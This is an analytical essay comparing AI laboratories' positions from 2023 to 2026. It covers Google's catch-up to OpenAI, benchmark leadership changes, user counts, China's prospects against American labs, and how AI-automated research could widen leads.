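Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken such a picture in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, one week after GPT-4 came out.

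Bard first ran on a small version of LaMDA, not on PaLM, which made Google's research look further behind than it was. But Google still trailed OpenAI after switching to a better model. PaLM 2, released in May 2023, scored 78% on MMLU, compared with GPT-4's 86%.

In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. The two had been building large models separately, PaLM at Brain and Chinchilla at DeepMind. For several years, DeepMind had also worked on problems such as protein folding, which earned Google little money. *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* (Bergen and Purnell, 2025) describes how DeepMind concentrated after the merger almost entirely on general models that could keep up with OpenAI's.

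### Eleven months to match GPT-4

The merged laboratory announced its first Gemini models on 6 December 2023. Google advertised that the largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4. But Gemini Ultra had produced 32 reasoned attempts at each question before settling on an answer, while GPT-4 had answered directly. The models were roughly level when tested the same way. Gemini Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3% with the longer procedure, and GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with the shorter one.

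Google released Gemini Ultra to subscribers on 8 February 2024, about 11 months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Gemini Ultra matched GPT-4 but not GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger version that OpenAI had been selling since November 2023.

The public mostly noticed Google's mistakes. In February 2024, Gemini's image generator drew historical figures with the wrong ethnicity, and Google admitted that it had "missed the mark". In May, the AI answers at the top of Google Search told people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks, because the search system had found jokes on the web and the model repeated them as advice. These errors were weak evidence of the underlying model's quality, but they do suggest that Pichai had been reasonable to worry about releasing LaMDA too early.

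### When Google first led

The date on which Google took the lead depends on the ranking.

| Event | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra roughly matches GPT-4 | 8 February 2024 | 14 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) leads Arena | 1 August 2024 | 20 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the Epoch Capabilities Index | 31 March 2025 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro leads Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index | 18 November 2025 | 36 | 32 |

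Google led Arena, where people vote for the answers they prefer, for only about two weeks before an updated OpenAI model took back first place.

Google's lead on Epoch AI's index was also brief, if it existed at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, two points more than OpenAI's o1, but their margins of error overlap. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 16 days later with 147.1. Epoch launched the index later that year, so nobody was following these scores at the time.

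The best-supported date for Google taking a clear lead is November 2025, when broad indexes from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI (2025) both ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) reports that the model scored three points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came first in five of ten tests, and gave Google the leading language model for the first time.

By this measure, Google took almost three times as long to pass OpenAI as to match GPT-4. GPT-4's scores were fixed, but OpenAI kept releasing better models while Google worked. People who cite the Google case as proof that a follower can catch up in a year are measuring the time to match GPT-4, while those who say it took three years are measuring the time to pass OpenAI.

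### OpenAI's own code red

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Gemini 3 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own. In a memo to staff, he called it "a critical time for ChatGPT", promised a new reasoning model the following week and delayed other projects, including advertising. Fortune (2025) reported that the code red would last eight weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and Fortune wrote that it put the company back on top of many closely watched benchmarks. Google's undisputed lead had lasted 23 days. Altman's code red memo may have brought the release forward, but OpenAI probably had most of the model ready when he wrote it, since nobody trains a new flagship model in ten days.

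### Google in 2026

That winter, Adrian Cox of Deutsche Bank saw "a very high probability" that Google would have the leading model at least into 2026, according to *Google raises AI stakes as OpenAI struggles to stay on top* (Wrede, 2025). His forecast held for about two months. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 53 and GPT-5.2 at 51, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

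By spring, attention had moved to Anthropic, whose coding tool had become very popular. In April, OpenAI returned to the top of several benchmarks with GPT-5.5. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* described an industry in which the leader changes every few months. In mid-2026, FutureSearch quoted scores from Epoch's index of 156 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161 for Claude Fable 5. The best score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so Google was about four months of progress behind Anthropic.

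Google then failed to release a successor. In May, Pichai said the next major model would come in June. Most people expected this to be Gemini 3.5 Pro, but it never came out, according to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026). For more than seven months, Google released only the smaller Flash models.

Programming was part of the problem, as Bloomberg reported (Southern, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*). Scores on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work in a computer's command line, support this, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at only about 4% and the best models of September at around 60%. Axios interviewed six current and former DeepMind employees in July. According to ifeng's Chinese summary of the Axios report, one who had worked on training models said that Google hadn't given priority to coding agents while it was hurrying to defend its search business against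 ChatGPT. If that is right, Google's response to the first code red helped cause the next delay.

The same employees described low morale, partly over an April agreement that lets the US military use Google's technology. Shazeer, who had returned in 2024 and helped lead Gemini, had left for OpenAI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Google denied that morale was slowing its model development. It said it was losing AI staff at a lower rate than a year earlier and that over 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted.

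Google recovered in the autumn as quickly as it had declined. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranked Google among the top three laboratories again on 30 September, and Google released three more models within the next seven weeks.

| Date | Google's newest large model | Score on the Intelligence Index | Main rival | Google's place among companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 points above its rival | GPT-5.1 | First |
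| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | Claude Opus 4.6, 53 | First |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, selected users only | 53 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Level with OpenAI, behind Anthropic |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, selected users only | 59 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | First |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 | Third |

These scores come from different versions of the index. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in February but 30 on the version in use by September. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests again in late October, Argon's score dropped from 53 to 50.

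If only public models count, Google did not regain the lead in the autumn. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon one point above Claude Opus 5.5, but only selected users had access to Carbon at the time. Google opened it to the public on 10 November (Franzen, 2026, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*), and by then Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2.

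Google nearly caught up with the leading models in October. Its Argon model scored 166 on Epoch's index, the same as Claude Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 became publicly available on 1 September and Argon on 13 October, so Google was at least six weeks behind, compared with several months in the summer.

In the latest rankings, Claude Fable 5.2 is first, GPT-6.2 Astra is second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third. Artificial Analysis placed Astra just below Fable 5.2 on 17 November (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and Neon one point below Astra a day later (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Fable 5.2 also set a record of 174 points on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026) also names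 Fable 5.2 and Astra as the leaders.

Google looks much further behind on harder tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 specialist tasks in fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%, while Carbon scored 10.9% and Neon 10.1%. The gap may be larger, because safety filters stopped Astra and Fable from attempting some tasks.

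Kan and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis, which had predicted Gemini's demise earlier in the year. "Clearly we were wrong," they wrote in November. Cox and SemiAnalysis made much the same forecasting mistake by treating a temporary position as a lasting trend.

### The race for users

Google's share of users has moved quite differently from its place in the model rankings. The two companies also count users differently, with OpenAI usually reporting weekly users of its products and Google reporting monthly users of the Gemini app.

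| Period | OpenAI, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| May 2026 | About 900 million | 900 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion, all products | Over 1 billion |

The autumn figures come from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* and PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). OpenAI's weekly users are also monthly users, so its monthly total must be at least 1.2 billion. OpenAI is still ahead, and by more than the table shows. It added about 400 million users in a year and Google added about 350 million, so Google grew slightly faster in percentage terms but did not narrow the gap in user numbers.

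The May figures led some people to call the race even. *How Google is starting to win the AI race*, a New York Times article in the Philadelphia Inquirer, put Gemini on a par with ChatGPT and described a growing belief in Silicon Valley that Google could win. Google's models were falling behind that same month, but the optimism was about distribution. Google can put Gemini into Search, Gmail, Maps and Android phones, and Apple agreed in January to base a future version of Siri on it.

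How many people use Google's AI also depends on what counts as use. The AI answers in Google Search reach people who never chose to use a chatbot and can't turn the answers off, and counting them would probably put Google well ahead. But according to Wrede, among the AI apps people choose to use, Gemini ranked only fifth by monthly users in October 2025, a month before Gemini 3 came out, behind ChatGPT and three Chinese apps.

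Having the best model helps win users, but apparently not much. Gemini gained about 250 million users between October 2025 and May 2026, when its models often led, and at least another 100 million in the following five months, when they mostly didn't. Anthropic, which has the best model, attracts few consumers. In May, estimated web visits to its Claude chatbot were about a thirtieth of Gemini's user count, though visits and users are not quite the same measure.

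### Why Google recovered

Google's recovery has at least four common explanations: its resources, its reorganisation, OpenAI's mistakes and the spread of methods between laboratories. Google probably needed both a great deal of compute and the ability to adopt other laboratories' methods to recover. Its reorganisation and OpenAI's mistakes better explain how soon it recovered and which company was ahead in a particular month.

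Bergen and Purnell emphasise Google's resources, which included steady profits, its own chips and data centres, and data from Search, Android and YouTube. Wrede reported that Google planned to invest up to $93 billion in AI in 2025. GPT-4 had needed about eight times as much compute as PaLM, and a company that could not afford such an increase would have struggled to match GPT-4 within a year.

But resources weren't enough in 2026. Google expected to spend about $190 billion this year, roughly twice its plan for 2025, and still went more than seven months without a new flagship model. Owning the computers wasn't necessary, either, since Anthropic reached the top with rented ones, including up to a million of Google's own TPUs under a deal from October 2025. Google's users brought in money and gave Gemini a market, but Anthropic built the best model without a large consumer audience.

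Researchers are harder to replace than users. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal with Shazeer's start-up that brought him back. Google released Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 after he returned. The timing suggests that his return helped, but hundreds of people worked on those models, and Gemini 4 came out after he had left again.

The merger of Brain and DeepMind probably saved time, since Google no longer had to split chips and staff between two competing projects. Its effect is otherwise difficult to judge, because the same organisation, under the same leader, produced Gemini 3 and then failed to release Gemini 3.5 Pro. In July, *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing* (Hsiao, 2026) described renewed questions about whether Google's sprawling structure had become a liability. Eight months earlier, Bergen and Purnell had counted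 the breadth of Google's business among its strengths.

The spread of methods seems more important. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and a Google reasoning model led Epoch's index less than seven months later. Epoch found that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. Without reasoning models, Google would have fallen about eight points further behind every year and could not have led in 2025. Google's own researchers had published an influential paper on step-by-step reasoning in January 2022, so the company didn't simply copy OpenAI. But OpenAI showed how much could be gained by training models to reason at length.

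A Google researcher had predicted something like this in an internal memo that leaked in May 2023, writing, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI." The memo was only half right, though Quartz called it close to prophecy. Methods did spread quickly. But the researcher also argued that open-source developers would overtake the big companies and that the industry cared too much about scale, and neither claim has held up so far.

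Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and left the company in January 2026, blames OpenAI for letting Google catch up. In Core Memory's interview *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), he argued that OpenAI should have stayed ahead given its head start, but that it made mistakes and moved too slowly. He also said that Google had made many good decisions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* summarises the interview. Tworek was vague about the mistakes, and he is not a neutral judge because he left to do riskier research than OpenAI allowed.

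Some evidence supports his view. GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Prediction markets had given OpenAI a 75% chance of having the best model, but the figure fell to 14% within an hour. Dozens of OpenAI's leading researchers had also left for Meta and for Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief.

OpenAI's o3 scored 147 on Epoch AI's index in April 2025. If OpenAI had kept improving at the usual 14 points a year, it would have reached about 155 by 18 November, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154. The margins of error are several points wide, so this rough comparison can't settle who would have been ahead, but the two companies would have been about level. OpenAI's slowness may therefore have decided who led that month, though Google would have been close behind in any case. Google had already matched GPT-4 in early 2024, well before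 the disappointment with GPT-5.

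## What the Google case implies about China

Google's recovery shows that a lead in AI can disappear within a few years, but it is weak evidence that China will overtake the United States. Google had plenty of chips and money, and it had only one company to pass. Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and less money, and they would have to pass Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some other cases are stronger evidence for China's chances, including its rise past Meta in open-weight models.

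### The argument step by step

People who cite Google rarely spell out their argument. A full version would go something like this.

1. OpenAI was well ahead of Google in late 2022.
2. Google drew level within a few years and then took the lead.
3. Chinese laboratories resemble Google in the ways that made its recovery possible.
4. The American lead over China resembles OpenAI's lead over Google.
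5. So the United States could lose its lead to China in the same way.

If "the United States could lose its AI lead to China" means only that this is possible, few people would disagree, and a single case like Google's is enough to prove it. For the Google case to show that this is likely, Chinese laboratories must resemble Google fairly closely, and the American lead must be as easy to lose as OpenAI's was.

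The argument's history is mostly right. OpenAI was ahead, at first more in products than in models, and Google later passed it but has not stayed in front. Google took about 11 months to match GPT-4, while this year's Chinese flagship models were about two to six months behind the frontier at release. China is therefore closer to the frontier now than Google was in 2023, which supports the argument.

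But Google gradually caught up, and China has not. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models stayed at least four months behind from 2023 until shortly before this year's flagships, which shows that a follower can remain a few months behind for a long time.

### Drawing near, drawing level and overtaking

"Catching up" can mean three things. A follower draws near when its lag in time or capability shrinks. It draws level when its best model matches the best one available on the same day. It overtakes when it ranks first on a broad measure and stays there after its rivals' next releases.

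DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on a few tests in January 2025. According to the State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, R1 scored 79.8% on competition mathematics, compared with 79.2% for o1, and was also slightly ahead on easier mathematics and software repairs. However, R1 was 130 days behind on the much broader Progress Index.

The State of AI Report counts a Chinese laboratory as having taken the lead only if it ranks first on a major broad leaderboard, such as Arena or the Intelligence Index, and the result survives routine updates. By the report's latest count, Chinese models had reached the top five on Arena but had not taken and held first place.

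Kimi K3.1 Pro shows why the condition about updates matters. In October, it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, as 佘宗明 reported. Its release also cut the gap between the best open and closed models on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to three, but the gap returned to 12 when the index's tests were changed a few days later. Even if Kimi had ranked first in October, it would have lost first place within the week.

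### How much Chinese laboratories resemble Google

| Resource | Google in late 2022 | Chinese laboratories in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Its own large data centres | About a tenth of the world's AI compute, spread across many companies |
| Money | Large profits from search advertising | About a sixth of American spending; start-ups depend on selling shares |
| Researchers | Inventors of the transformer, and two leading laboratories | Many skilled young researchers, with little compute each |
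| Access to chips | Its own TPUs, and no export controls | Weaker Chinese chips; legal limits on buying and renting American ones |
| Users | Search, Android and YouTube worldwide | Hundreds of millions at home, who pay little |
| Access to the leader's methods | Its own research and public papers; OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret | Papers, hiring and distillation, against growing defences |

China and Google are most alike in their researchers. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists a large pool of engineering talent among China's main strengths. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who has helped build several open models, visited Chinese laboratories in April. In an interview published by 虎嗅网, *美国AI研究员Nathan Lambert中国行* (2026), he described researchers in their early twenties who already work on core projects and learn new methods quickly.

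However, these researchers have much less compute, a handicap that Google's researchers did not have in 2022. Lambert writes in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Moonshot's staff were shocked when he joked that an OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100s' worth of compute.

Chips are a bigger difference. Most teams Lambert visited trained on Nvidia chips and found Huawei's good enough only for running finished models. But Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul. LongCat was popular with programmers on a marketplace where price matters a lot, so its popularity doesn't show that it was near the frontier.

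Chinese laboratories also get less useful information from their users. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that reinforcement learning has made professionals' use of a model for real work more valuable, because a developer can train on their feedback. Many of those professionals use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Doubao has a huge audience, but conversations with casual users probably teach a model less about difficult programming.

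Chinese laboratories may have about as much access to the leader's methods as Google had. 佘宗明 cites Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that they do not depend on distillation, since Moonshot improved the model after American companies had strengthened their defences against it. This is some evidence, but Moonshot could have trained on answers it had collected from American models earlier.

ByteDance is the Chinese company most like Google. It has a profitable advertising business, a large consumer audience, chips of its own design and good credit. If Google's resources explain its recovery, ByteDance should be the Chinese company that reaches the frontier. So far, the much poorer Moonshot has come closer. Either ByteDance is still early in a recovery like Google's, or resources matter less among Chinese laboratories than the comparison with Google suggests.

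### Meta's loss of the open-weight lead

A rich company can lose a lead to much poorer Chinese ones, as Meta did. Its Llama models were the best-known open-weight models in 2023 and 2024. Cloutier and colleagues compared models on tests from that period, scoring each as a percentage of the best result. Llama 2 scored 40% when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76%. A year later, Llama 3.1 scored 86%, and by Raschka's measure it was only 71 days behind the frontier.

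DeepSeek then reached 94 with V3 in December 2024, almost level with GPT-4o at 96. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025, and Lambert dates the end of American leadership in open models to summer 2025. Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) lists the key open-weight releases since 2023. Ten of the eleven releases from December 2024 to August 2026 are Chinese.

This is probably the best precedent for China overtaking the US, because the winners had far less money and compute than Meta. But Meta was not at the overall frontier, and it partly left the contest. Lambert thinks Meta and other large American companies had business reasons not to commit fully to open models. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was a closed model. It scored 154.6 on Epoch's index, above every Chinese model released that month and about four months behind OpenAI.

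Chinese labs have since passed Meta's closed models too. In July, Lambert ranked Meta sixth in the world, behind Moonshot and Z.ai. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Kimi had also beaten Meta's newer Muse Wonder on the Intelligence Index.

American companies have begun to release strong open models again. According to *Podcast #21* (Lambert, 2026), Amazon's Ergo scores 38 on the newest version of that index, between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Lambert and his co-host were surprised because Amazon had shut down its AGI laboratory in July.

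### xAI's rise and fall

xAI reached the frontier faster than any of these companies. Elon Musk founded it in 2023, and in July 2025 its Grok 4 scored 147.1 on Epoch's index, the same as OpenAI's o3. It shared first place for about four weeks, until GPT-5 came out.

Nine months later, Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, below both GPT-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which was released the same week. Moonshot had already passed Grok 4 in January with Kimi K2.5. By Epoch's rough estimates, Kimi K2.5 used about an 86th of Grok 4's training compute.

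A newcomer with enough compute can evidently reach the top within about two years, but compute doesn't keep it there. Lambert still ranked xAI fourth in July and thought its team deserved more credit. For China, xAI's fall is more encouraging than its rise. Chinese companies can't buy compute on the scale that xAI did, but xAI's fall shows that they can pass American companies that have it.

### Anthropic's rise past richer rivals

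Anthropic led Epoch's index with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, then trailed for about two years. In May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 scored four points below o3. Cloutier and colleagues write that Anthropic made Claude the default model for programming agents at the time instead of competing for first place in mathematics and reasoning.

Programming turned out to be what companies would pay for. Anthropic hoped to reach $30 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026 and did so eight months early, Axios reported. In June, Claude Fable 5 took first place on Epoch's index with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro, according to ProPakistani. The two were nearly level in Epoch's later figures, but Anthropic has since taken a clearer lead with Fable 5.2.

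Google and Meta both had far larger profits than Anthropic, so a laboratory doesn't have to be the richest to overtake its rivals. But Anthropic still spent far more on compute than either Z.ai or MiniMax, two Chinese laboratories. A Chinese laboratory could follow a similar path by finding a valuable use of AI that the leaders have neglected, but it would then need enough revenue to buy compute, and permission to buy it.

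### Turnover within China

Leads within China are even shorter. By Epoch's scores, the company with the best Chinese model changed six times from November 2025 to May 2026.

| Month | New best Chinese model | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 146.1 |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.6 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 148.4 |
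| March 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Alibaba | 149.4 |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | 150.7 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 151.4 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 153.2 |

Most of these steps are smaller than the margins of error, so the exact order is uncertain, but it seems clear that no Chinese company could stay ahead of the others for long. Lambert wrote in November 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025) that some Chinese companies began working on foundation models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to roughly match the best open models.

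This rapid turnover makes sense because the laboratories publish their methods, release their weights and train with similar amounts of compute. Epoch's estimates of training compute for models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai over this period differ by a factor of about two. American laboratories share much less with Chinese ones and have much more compute, so turnover within China is weak evidence of how easily a Chinese company could pass Anthropic.

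### Which followers caught up

| Follower | Compared with | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2025 | OpenAI | Rich | Overtook, then lost the lead |
| xAI, 2023–2026 | OpenAI | Rich | Drew level, then fell back |
| Meta, 2023–2026 | Best closed models | Rich | Drew near, then fell back |
| Anthropic, 2024–2026 | OpenAI and Google | Poorer than Google, but still rich | Overtook |
| Chinese laboratories, 2024–2025 | Meta's open models | Poor | Overtook |
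| Chinese laboratories, 2025–2026 | Each other | Similar | Overtook repeatedly |
| Chinese laboratories, 2023–2026 | Best American model | Poor | Drew near |

Followers with ample compute had mixed results, so compute alone is not enough. But no laboratory short of compute has taken first place on a broad index. Followers with little compute overtook a company with more only when that company made mistakes or lost interest.

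OpenAI was a much smaller company when it first overtook Google, and its rise is in some ways a better model for China than Google's recovery. But OpenAI had the advantage in the resource that mattered, using far more compute for GPT-4 than Google had for PaLM. To do the same, a Chinese laboratory would have to use more compute than Anthropic on a single model, which looks very hard under the current chip rules.

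These few cases can't establish a general rule. They are also the famous ones, and many laboratories that tried and failed to catch up have been forgotten, so the table probably makes catching up look easier than it is.

### How often the top place has changed hands

According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 held first place on its index for about a year, and no later model has held it for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes in first place after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in early 2024, with each leader typically lasting about seven weeks.

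That is a count of models, and many of the changes happened when a laboratory replaced its own leading model, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5.5. The lead has passed from one laboratory to another at least seven times since 2023.

| Date | New leading laboratory | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus |
| By December 2024 | OpenAI | o1 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
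| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |

The count leaves out xAI's tie in July 2025. It could also be slightly too low, because OpenAI may have briefly regained the lead between Anthropic's two leading models of 2024.

The lead has never passed from one country to another, but this is weaker evidence of American strength than it sounds. If each new leader had a probability p of being Chinese, the probability of seven American leaders in a row would be (1 − p)^7. That is 48% for p = 10%, and it falls to 5% only at p = 35%. The record therefore rules out a large chance of a Chinese leader at each change, but not a modest one.

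China's lag is more informative. If a typical model leads for seven weeks, the top place changes about twice more before a follower four months behind reaches the same level. Bad luck alone doesn't explain why Chinese laboratories are that far behind.

### Passing one company or three

Google needed OpenAI to slow down for only a few months, but a Chinese laboratory needs all three leading American companies to do badly at once. Suppose each company has a 30% chance of being in a slump at any time. If the slumps are independent, all three are in one only 2.7% of the time (0.3^3). The numbers are made up, but the national lead should be much safer than any one company's lead.

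The slumps may not be independent. All three companies would suffer if the stock market crashed or if a technical approach they all relied on stopped working. In October, only Anthropic had a model ranked above Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index.

Having many laboratories, however, helps China, because the best of many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few. Suppose American laboratories are on average six months ahead of Chinese ones, with a standard deviation of two months among the laboratories within each country. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of three laboratories is expected to be 0.85 standard deviations above average, and the best of 20 is expected to be 1.87 above.

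The best Chinese laboratory would then be 3.7 months ahead of its country's average, and the best American one 1.7 months ahead of its own. This would shorten the national lag from six months to four. Depth would close the gap completely only if the laboratories differed by about three times as much. The real benefit is probably smaller, because Chinese laboratories share methods and face the same chip shortage, so their results are likely to be similar.

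### What experts expect

Lambert's view changed during 2026. In February, he wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) that open models would most likely stay six to nine months behind, because closed laboratories keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. He later predicted that American closed laboratories would clearly draw ahead. In the interview published on 8 July, he expected the accepted gap between the two countries to reach six to nine months, or even a year, within 12 months.

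Kimi K3 came out the following week and surprised him. He cut his estimate of the gap to three to five months and wrote that people should now give more weight to the possibility that China would take the outright lead. His main reason was efficiency. Chinese laboratories had raised far less capital than American ones, yet Moonshot was still competing with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Moonshot says that its new methods made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2, which was a year older. That is impressive, but less than the sixfold yearly improvement that seems a reasonable middle estimate for the whole field. The figure may leave out some gains from reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that Moonshot is improving faster than its American rivals. Lambert himself noted that catching up takes fewer resources than inventing the next approach.

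Lambert has said he could be proved wrong if a fundamental innovation, such as a way to train models at less than a hundredth of the cost, let open models win. He considers China the most likely place for such a discovery. He expected Chinese laboratories to run short of money as early as late 2026, with the effects on their models visible three to nine months later. If they keep raising money and stay no more than five months behind through 2027, his case for a widening gap will look weak.

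Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only "a matter of months" behind. But he said Chinese laboratories had yet to show that they could go beyond the frontier with something as new as the transformer. To change his mind, one of them would presumably have to make a discovery that gives it the best model and that American laboratories have to copy. DeepSeek's attention methods and ByteDance's looped model are useful inventions, but neither gave its developer the best model. Hassabis competes with these companies, though his estimate of the lag was generous to them.

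Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the Chinese start-up 01.AI, is more optimistic about China. He told Reuters in March 2025 that China had been six to nine months behind in everything, but was now about three months behind in some core technologies and ahead in a few areas. His view would be less plausible if the lag on broad tests grew back beyond six months, or if Chinese models led in nothing important over a run of releases. Lee has a stake in the success of Chinese AI, but his estimate is close to what independent testers have found.

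Gul thinks China may never have one company that beats the American leaders at everything, so people waiting for one may be watching for the wrong event. Different Chinese companies could each lead in a different field, as ByteDance nearly does in video with its Seedance model. This view would be harder to defend if only two or three Chinese AI companies survived, and Lambert does expect some start-ups to run out of money. It would also be weaker if one general model became the best at nearly every task, because leading in separate fields would then be worth little.

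Kyle Chan puts more weight on Chinese companies' lack of capital as well as compute. Chan would drop these doubts only if Chinese laboratories paid for training runs as large as the leading American ones and found the chips for them. Chinese start-ups raised much more money in 2026 than in 2025, but the November rule on renting chips abroad makes the money harder to spend.

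## How automated research and deliberate pauses could change the lead

In the cases so far, people did most of the research, and companies usually built models about as fast as they could. But AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading American laboratories, which could let a small lead grow. OpenAI also stopped some of its training twice in 2026 for safety reasons, and longer pauses could end a lead. So far, automation has sped up development much more than pauses have slowed it.

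### How a small lead could grow

An AI model that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results helps its developer finish the next model sooner. If that next model is a better researcher, the one after it arrives sooner still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and an extreme version is called an intelligence explosion. A laboratory that is a few months ahead reaches each stage of the loop a few months earlier, and during those months it improves faster than its rivals, so its lead in capability grows. After a large enough explosion, its rivals might be unable to catch up.

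Suppose effective compute grows twelvefold a year and a follower is three months behind. The leader then has about 1.9 times as much effective compute (12^(3/12)). If progress doubles in speed, the effect on the lead depends on why the follower was behind.

| Case | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the old pace | 1.9 times | 3 months |
| Both twice as fast, follower needs three months to copy | 3.5 times | 3 months |
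| Both twice as fast, follower limited by compute | 1.9 times | 1.5 months |
| Only the leader twice as fast, after one year | 22 times | 7.5 months |

A follower that needs three months to copy the leader's advances will still be three months behind. But the leader now makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in six months, so its advantage rises from 1.9 times to 12^(6/12), or 3.5 times. If a shortage of compute holds the follower back instead, the leader's advantage stays at 1.9 times and the lag halves. If only the leader speeds up, both the lag and the advantage grow.

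Chinese laboratories seem to be held back by both a shortage of compute and the time they need to learn new methods. With the middle growth rates used earlier and a half-year delay in learning methods, the lag would shorten from about nine months to eight if better algorithms doubled the pace of progress. The shorter lag would be a very misleading measure of China's position, because the American advantage in effective compute would rise from 14 times to 77 times.

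### How much research AI already does

The best evidence comes from METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete. A small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research, drawing on internal data and about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

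Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively credits AI with about 80% of it. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

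Outsiders can't check much of this. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers," so it evidently thinks competitors could benefit from copying its methods for automating research.

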